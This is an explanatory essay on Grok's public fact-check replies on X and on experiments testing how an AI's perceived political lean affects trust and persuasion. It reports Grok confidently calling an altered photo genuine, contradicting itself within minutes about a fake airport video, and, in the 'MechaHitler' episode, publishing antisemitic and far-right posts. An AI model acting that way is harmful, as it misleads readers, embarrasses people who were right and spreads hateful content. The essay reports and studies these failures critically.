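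The dispute in July 2026 was about a checkable fact. David Freeman, a conservative commentator who posts on X as "Gunther Eagleman" to more than 1.5 million followers, pressed Grok to accept that Donald Trump's opponents had stolen the 2020 election. Raw Story, a left-leaning outlet, quotes the exchange in *MAGA pundit implodes debating Grok about Trump* (2026), though the headline is more dramatic than the posts. Grok replied that the states had certified the results and that courts had found too little evidence to change them. Freeman answered, "2020 was stolen." When Grok repeated its position, he asked whether former vice-president Mike Pence had helped to cover up the theft. Grok said no, and Freeman called Pence a traitor.

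Freeman never conceded, but he did change the subject, a common way to leave a losing argument without admitting error. He had called on Grok himself and was the person it corrected, and he could have had the same argument in a private chat. He may have chosen a public thread so his followers would see him challenge Grok, in which case he was unlikely to back down in front of them.

Freeman had been involved in a similar dispute a year earlier, though that time someone else called in Grok. In June 2025 he posted that support for "the violent Democrat Party" had collapsed. A user then asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and Andrei (2025) quotes its reply that the data pointed to the right. The user had asked about violence, so the reply didn't settle whether support had collapsed. According to Serrano's *'Major Fail'*, Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok,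 publicly called the answer a "major fail". People who sided with Freeman could then cite Musk to dispute Grok's answer.

Deleted posts are harder to connect to Grok's replies. In September 2026, Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, shared a fake picture of Trump with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and several technology executives, and called it "Photo of the year". Novak (2026) reports in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass* that Waltz later deleted the post, but doesn't report that a Grok reply prompted him to. Waltz could have deleted it after hearing from a colleague, reading the comments, or looking at the picture again.

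The large datasets can't fill this gap because deleted posts drop out of them. Bobek and colleagues left out exchanges in which they could no longer retrieve the prompt or the reply. In Wack and Warren's sample, 11.5% of the questioned posts had been deleted, made private or removed by August 2026, and the main analysis excluded them. Some of the people who wrote those posts may have retracted their claims because of Grok. To estimate how many, researchers would need to know how often similar posts disappear when nobody tags Grok.

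These few cases are also a poor guide to how people usually respond, because a congresswoman scolding a chatbot about God is more likely to be reported than a user who admits to misreading a chart. Among thousands of requests a day, many authors presumably concede, ignore the reply or never see it. The reports also don't show what anyone believed. Greene and Freeman both had strong reasons to hold their ground in public, whatever they privately thought of Grok's answers.

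### When Grok is wrong in public

A mistaken correction can embarrass someone who was right. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted genuine photos, and users tagged Grok to check them. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that in one reply Grok dated the images to the US withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. One user accused Newsom of "sharing fake photos" and cited a screenshot of another Grok reply as proof. The fact-checker PolitiFact found the AI verdicts were wrong. A governor has a press office and can expect journalists to look into such an accusation. Dana would have to defend herself, and sceptical readers might mistake an accurate defence for stubbornness.

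Grok can also contradict itself. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, a user posted an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, insisted that it was real, and challenged people to check it with Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, it contradicted him. DFRLab found that other users then tagged Grok 353 times under the video, which reached 6.8 million views, and received 312 answers. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's answers described the video as showing damage to Tel Aviv's airport. It sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. The answers became more accurate once Grok could cite the note, although some still treated the video as real.

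With answers this unstable, people can keep asking until they get the one they want. If each answer had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, the chance of at least one confirmation in three attempts would be

$$1 - 0.69^3 \approx 67\%.$$

In practice the answers probably weren't independent, because wording and timing affect them. But an author in this position could easily find a favourable reply to share, and readers who saw only one reply would not know that others contradicted it.

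Grok can also make the opposite mistake and support something false, as it did with an altered photograph from Trump's state dinner for Xi in September 2026. The picture seemed to show Musk balancing cutlery on his finger. When Novak asked whether it was real, Grok said yes, and after further questions it answered that it was sure and saw no sign of manipulation. The original photograph, which was available online, showed no such trick. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both identified the altered version as fake, and Microsoft's Copilot found too little evidence to decide.

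Novak doesn't say that he asked in a public thread, so this is evidence about Grok's accuracy more than about public correction. In a public thread, the same answer would have seemed to vindicate the person who posted the fake. It would also have made the requester look foolish for doubting it, and might have discouraged him from asking again.

These errors seem most likely during breaking news. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists false answers about the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia, the killing of Alex Pretti, and US strikes on Iran. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (ASL19, 2026) reports that manipulated content was far more plentiful and spread much further in the 2026 war with Iran than in earlier conflicts. People therefore have the most reason to ask Grok for help when it is least dependable.

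When Grok makes a mistake in a public thread, other people can point it out. Mantzarlis notes that even X's head of product has publicly corrected Grok. But this works only if informed people read the reply, so one with 44 impressions and no responses may go uncorrected.

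## Experiments on trust when the AI is seen as partisan

When a Grok reply gives no link, Dana and her readers must decide how far to trust Grok, and many will consider which side they think it is on. People might ignore an AI that they associate with the other party. But a partisan source can also be unusually convincing when it contradicts its own side. This could apply to Grok, whose owner has well-known politics. Three experiments from 2026 tested how much an AI's apparent politics matters. A warning that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it about a quarter less persuasive, and Grok's name split people's responses by party, but chatbots built to lean left or right were mostly persuasive to people on both sides.

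### The logic of a biased adviser

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) works out how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's model to foreign policy. If a general who nearly always favours military action advises against it, the president learns something that a neutral adviser couldn't have told her.

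The same reasoning works for fact-checks. Let *p* be the probability that a reader gives to a claim being false before seeing the verdict. Let *a* be the chance that the source calls the claim false if it is false, and *b* the chance that the source calls it false if it is true. By Bayes' rule, after a verdict of "false" the reader should believe that the claim is false with probability

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

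Suppose an onlooker has no idea whether Dana's statistic is right, so *p* is 50%. The table compares three invented sources.

| Source | Says "false" if the claim is false (*a*) | Says "false" if the claim is true (*b*) | Onlooker's probability that the claim is false, after "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Leans towards the claim | 60% | 3% | 95% |
| Leans against the claim | 97% | 50% | 66% |

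The higher the ratio of *a* (the chance that a source rejects a false claim) to *b* (the chance that it rejects a true one), the stronger a rejection is as evidence that the claim is false. This ratio is 9 for the neutral source, 20 for the one that leans towards the claim and about 2 for the one that leans against it. The source that leans towards the claim hardly ever rejects it when it is true, so its rejection is strong evidence. But the neutral source is more accurate overall. If half of all claims are false, it is right 90% of the time, while the source that leans towards the claim is right only 78.5% of the time because it fails to reject four in ten false claims.

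Suppose Dana's statistic embarrasses a Democratic mayor and readers think Grok favours Republicans. Grok's verdict of "false" should then persuade both Democrats and Republicans more than the same verdict from a neutral bot. If Dana had instead exaggerated the mayor's success, readers would have expected Grok to say "false", and the verdict should persuade them much less.

Calvert also showed that seeking advice from one's own side can be rational. Suppose Dana is 80% sure of her statistic and would delete the post only if she became at least 75% sure that it was wrong. With the same three sources, hearing "false" from the neutral one would make her 69% sure that it was wrong, compared with 33% for the hostile one and 83% for the friendly one. Only the friendly source could change what she does, so it is the only one worth asking, even though asking only that source would look closed-minded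 to an outsider.

The model assumes that readers think the source responds to the truth at least a little. A reader who thinks Grok's verdicts are unrelated to the facts sets *a* equal to *b* and never changes her belief. If a reader thinks Grok deliberately misleads people, and calls 40% of false claims and 60% of true ones "false", then a "false" verdict should lower her probability that the claim is false from 50% to 40%. This backfire would be logical given her opinion of Grok.

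### Corrections from unexpected people

The best-known test of this idea with human sources is the political scientist Adam Berinsky's 2010 experiment on "death panels", which Cooperman, in *Brief 31*, summarises. Opponents of President Obama's health care law had spread a rumour that sick patients would have to go before a government panel to get care. Berinsky showed some people the rumour alone. Others also read a rebuttal with facts from a doctors' association and a retired people's association, and some of them saw an additional quote debunking the rumour from either a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman. These are the results for the 876 people who had paid close attention:

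| What people read | Rejected the rumour | Supported the law |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 51% |
| Rumour only | 46% | 42% |
| Rumour and non-partisan facts | 60% | 46% |
| The same, plus a Republican | 69% | 48% |
| The same, plus a Democrat | 60% | 37% |

The Republican's correction increased rejection of the rumour by nine points more than the non-partisan facts did, while the Democrat's did no better than the facts, as the model predicts. But the nine-point difference was not statistically significant, and after a week rejection in the Republican group had dropped by ten points. The Democrat's correction also seems to have reduced support for the law without making people more likely to accept the rumour, so a partisan source can affect attitudes and factual beliefs differently.

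Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, tested news outlets four days before the 2024 US presidential election. Participants estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning, read an expert's forecast, and estimated it again. The same forecast appeared in either the *New York Times* or Fox News. The researchers measured how far people moved as the change in the logarithm of the odds:

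$$\log\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{1-P_{\text{after}}} - \log\frac{P_{\text{before}}}{1-P_{\text{before}}}$$

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, this equals the logarithm of *a*/*b*, so it measures how strong the person took the evidence to be. On this scale, going from 80% to 90% is exactly twice as large a change as going from 50% to 60%.

Republicans changed their beliefs most when the *New York Times* carried the forecast of a Trump win, and Democrats did so most when Fox News carried the forecast of a Trump defeat. Bronnikov and colleagues conclude that surprise mattered more than trust in the outlet. However, the surprising news was welcome in both cases. Dana would get unwelcome news from an AI she might regard as friendly, and people may be much less willing to accept that kind of surprise.

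An experiment on Twitter corrections gives the model less support. Wang and Feldman (2025), in *Source Matters?*, found that most people paid little attention to who had made a correction. Corrections from politically friendly sources were no more effective, but those from unfriendly sources were less effective. Unfriendly sources can still be useful, though, since warnings from partisan fact-checkers can effectively correct people's false beliefs about political misinformation (*Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, 2025).

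### Which side Grok appears to be on

Grok began at Elon Musk's xAI and now belongs to his company SpaceXAI. Musk served in the Trump administration in 2025 before he and the president fell out. After he left, YouGov found that he was still much more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, fewer than 10% of whom viewed him favourably. AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025) found that 57% of Americans had an unfavourable impression of him in June 2025.

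Musk has complained that AI models lean left because of "woke" training data, and in June 2025 he publicly disowned Grok's answer about political violence. In July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that users accused Grok of tilting to the right. Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

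The "MechaHitler" episode that summer was more serious. Grok published many antisemitic and far-right posts after xAI updated it to be less politically correct. The company then reversed the changes and apologised. This account comes from the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which drew on an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams.

Grok has continued to change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same questions about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July, using simulated users with different politics. With a strongly liberal user, Grok's average score for its stance on abortion fell from 9.24 to 4.41, a big change in five months. However, these averages come from only 34 and 44 answers, because Grok took a position in fewer than a third of its answers each time.

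*Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, October 2026) describes a test in which Convovo, a research and design studio, told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. Even in heavily Democratic districts, Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the developer interface, which it said doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The result shows which way each model leans when forced to choose, but gives little evidence of how it would check a crime statistic.

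Earlier tests, by contrast, suggested that Grok's answers leaned left. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people from both parties thought that nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the questions. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers, reports that participants rated Grok furthest to the left. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that when the *Washington Post* tested several chatbots in 2026, Grok leaned left along with the others.

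Readers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Grok depending on whether they think of its owner or remember its answers. In the biased-adviser model, a verdict gets extra weight only if it is unexpected. Grok has rejected Republicans' posts more often than Democrats', and someone who has noticed this should be less surprised when it rejects another Republican's post. The extra weight Grok's verdicts get from contradicting its owner's side should shrink as people get used to them.

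#### Polls of trust by party

No published poll appears to break down trust in Grok by party. YouGov found that Grok's general impression score in Britain was −22.4, compared with an average of −1.2 for AI companies, but the reasons probably include its deepfakes as well as its politics.

American polls about other AI companies, or about chatbots in general, show modest partisan differences. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. For Anthropic, the gap was one point. Power 107's *Poll* found in June 2026 that 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased political information, with little difference between the parties. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* found in March 2026 that 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable using a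 chatbot to help choose a candidate.

A company's reputation doesn't reliably predict whether people think its AI is biased. OpenAI is more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, but in an experiment conducted a few months before the Axios poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

### Warning people that ChatGPT favours the other party

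*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports the most direct test of how perceived bias affects an AI's power to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 4, had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT tried to talk them out of the belief, and rated it again. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to be as persuasive as possible without making up evidence.

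Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- The general warning said that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people shouldn't treat them as the final word.
- The light partisan warning said that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read that it drew heavily on mainstream media, universities and progressive websites. Democrats read that it drew heavily on cable news, X and conservative websites.
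- The strong partisan warning added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and saw a photo of him with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photo of him with Trump at the White House.

All the facts about Altman were true and both photos were real, so he could pass for a partisan of either side.

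In the control group, agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points on average. It fell by 0.93 after the light partisan warning and by 0.86 after the strong one. The strong warning therefore removed

$$\frac{1.20 - 0.86}{1.20} \approx 28\%$$

of the effect, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. Fewer people changed their minds completely, too. In the control group, 34.4% either dropped their agreement to zero or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning.

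The general warning made almost no difference. Being told that an AI may be biased evidently doesn't bother people unless the bias is against them. Adding Altman and the photos to the claim about training data had little further impact, since the light warning had already removed 23% of the effect.

ChatGPT changed people's minds almost three-quarters as much with the strong warning as without it. The warnings worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans (*p* = .40 for the difference), and the researchers found no sign that they worked better on strong partisans or on people who disliked the other party more.

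#### People argued more

People might have resisted by paying less attention, by dismissing what ChatGPT wrote, or by arguing with it. To find out, the researchers had another OpenAI model read pairs of transcripts and pick the one in which the participant was more argumentative. They did the same for dismissiveness. They then gave each transcript a score $\theta$ so that the differences between scores fitted the model's choices:

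$$P(i \text{ more argumentative than } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

For example, a transcript that scores one point higher than another should win the comparison about 73% of the time.

After the strong warning, people wrote and argued more. They showed little sign of losing interest or becoming more dismissive. This is somewhat encouraging for private correction, since a chatbot can answer objections.

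The warnings may also make people harder to correct later. People who had read the strong warning were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20), and their general trust in chatbots fell slightly (*d* = −0.10).

#### A test that the biased-adviser model fails

Much of this fits the biased-adviser model. If a Republican believes that tax cuts pay for themselves and learns that ChatGPT leans left, she should expect it to disagree with her whether or not she is right, and so should give its arguments less weight.

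But some participants held a false belief that is more typical of the other party. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left and then see it argue against rent control. According to the model, the warning should make ChatGPT more convincing, because it is arguing against its own side. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings still made ChatGPT less persuasive to these participants. The Republican may not have thought of rent control as a left-wing policy, or the warning may have made him see ChatGPT as an opponent. Either way, participants seem to have judged ChatGPT by whether it was on their side, not by whether its position was surprising.

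### Naming Grok and naming Perplexity

*@Grok Is This True?* tested real brand names, without any warning, in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. LLM fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate overall. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

The contrast suggests that the problem was Grok's reputation rather than one party's general dislike of AI fact-checks. It also fits the experiments in which a generic AI label made little difference to belief. Grok's name is always visible on X, so users there normally see its fact-checks under the condition that divided people.

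The paper's abstract doesn't give the direction or size of the split. Republicans probably moved more than Democrats, given what each party thinks of Musk and which of them uses Grok more, but that is a guess. If they did, the split could count against the biased-adviser model or be consistent with it, depending on which claims Grok was checking. The table shows what should happen if everyone thinks Grok leans right.

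| Grok says "false" about | If people reason like Calvert's decision maker | If people distrust the other side's AI |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that helps Republicans | Both parties move more than they would for a neutral bot | Republicans move more than Democrats |
| A claim that helps Democrats | Both parties move less than they would for a neutral bot | Republicans move more than Democrats |

In the model, readers' responses depend on whether the verdict suits the AI's side, not on their own party, so a split by party looks more like ordinary distrust. However, rational readers could also split by party if they disagreed about how accurate Grok is. Suppose a Republican thinks Grok calls 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones "false", while a Democrat thinks the figures are 55% and 45%. If both initially thought a claim was 50% likely to be false, a "false" verdict would raise that to 90%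 for the Republican but only 55% for the Democrat. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how accurate they think Grok is and which way it leans, then compare their responses to verdicts that suit its side and verdicts that don't.

### Chatbots built to lean left or right

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two partisan AI fact-checkers and tested them on 705 Americans. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. One had instructions to reflect left-wing principles and could search only left-leaning outlets, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Each began its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", gave its sources, and where possible cited a fact-checking organisation such as Snopes.

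Participants saw a list of outlets that each bot would use, such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and the links in the answers were blue or red, but nobody told them that the bots were partisan. They rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, talked to a bot about each one, and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used each bot for four headlines. In the second, 293 people each chose one bot and used it throughout.

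| The bot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Labelling a true headline "false" lowered people's trust in it at least as much as doing the same to a false headline, partly because people trusted true headlines more to begin with, so their trust could drop further. The bots made fairly few such mistakes, with the left-leaning one labelling 88% to 91% of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80% to 91%, depending on the study and the type of headline. But the bots could consult professional fact-checks, which don't yet exist for much of what people ask Grok about.

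No group rated the headlines twice without talking to a bot, so some of the change may come from people adjusting their answers because the researchers asked again. Being asked again can't explain why trust went up or down according to the verdict.

#### How much the lean mattered

He and colleagues measured each participant's political distance from the bot and from the headline, using seven-point scales from liberal to conservative. For false headlines, the case most like Dana's, distance from the bot made no detectable difference.

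For true headlines in the first study, it mattered a little. According to the researchers' regression, each further step between the participant and the bot changed the gain in trust by

$$0.099 - 0.051 \times \text{distance from the headline}.$$

When the headline was one step from the participant's own politics, a more distant bot was very slightly more convincing (+0.05 per step), but when the headline was five steps away, a more distant bot was less convincing (−0.16 per step).

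This is roughly what the biased-adviser model predicts. A conservative should be more impressed when a left-leaning bot confirms a headline that favours Republicans than when it confirms one that favours Democrats, because he expects the bot to do the latter. But the match isn't complete. For headlines close to people's own politics, the differences between bots were not significant by themselves. For distant headlines, the bots that people saw as centrist clearly did better, whereas the model predicts that bots from their own side would.

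Given the choice, people mostly picked the bot that matched their politics. In the second study, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives the right-leaning one. Calvert showed that this can be sensible if people believe a bot that shares their politics when it disagrees with them. In this experiment they generally did, since trust in false headlines fell by 0.85 points on average after a correct verdict.

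### Why the results differ

| | How people learned about the AI's politics | What the researchers measured | Effect of the AI's politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | A warning just before the conversation | Agreement with a false belief of their own | 28% less persuasion after the strong warning |
| *@Grok Is This True?* | The AI's name | Accuracy of beliefs | A split by party for Grok and none for Perplexity |
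| He and colleagues | News outlets, links and the wording of answers | Trust in headlines | None for false headlines and little for true ones |

Messages about the AI's politics seem to have mattered more when they were clearer. The warning told people explicitly that ChatGPT was biased against their side, just before they talked to it. With the partisan bots, people had to work out the politics for themselves, and many saw little difference. On average, they judged the bot from their own side to be closer to them, but the two sets of ratings overlapped a good deal. A brand name is somewhere in between, because it carries a strong political meaning, but only for people who follow the news about Musk.

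The bots' answers also included links that participants could see. They might find a report from a news agency or a fact-checker convincing even if they disliked the bot that found it. Most of Grok's replies on X don't name a source or give a link, so readers who distrust Grok have less reason to believe them. The results for the partisan bots may therefore overstate how persuasive Grok's replies are.

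The subject of the correction probably mattered too. Participants had just stated their own views on tax cuts and rent control, which are tied to people's values, while the headlines came from somebody else and were mostly matters of fact. Trust in a headline is also not quite the same as belief, since someone can think a headline is true and still distrust it for being slanted.

Another problem is that He and colleagues asked people about the bots' apparent politics only after they had used the bots. Someone who disliked a verdict might have judged the bot politically distant for that reason, so the link between distance and trust could arise because the verdict affected perceived bias. Random assignment in the ChatGPT experiment rules this out, so that experiment is the best evidence that perceived bias reduces persuasion.

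### Partisan distrust in front of allies

Participants in these experiments answered alone, so none had to accept or reject a correction from a supposedly hostile AI in front of members of their own party.

In a public thread, those people could supply the warning themselves. When Grok contradicts Dana, one of her followers might reply that nobody should listen to Musk's chatbot, or that it gets everything from the liberal media. That could be more persuasive than a researcher's warning because it comes from someone she knows. It would also let her save face by dismissing Grok without addressing the police figures. That would be harder if she had always praised Grok as the one honest AI.

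Onlookers' distrust of the AI could also affect whether Dana retracts the claim, even if her own belief stays the same. In the earlier example about reputation, ignoring any hurt to her pride, she gains by retracting only if more than half of her followers believe the AI. If 60% of them would believe an AI with no known politics, and a reputation for favouring the other side reduced that share by 28%, it would fall to about 43%. A fairly modest loss of trust could therefore turn pressure to retract into pressure to stand firm, although the 28% is the size of the effect on private persuasion and is used here only for illustration.

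Researchers could show people the same Grok reply to one of their own posts, with or without comments from fellow partisans dismissing it. They would then need to ask participants privately what they believed, and separately see what they were willing to write where their allies could read it.
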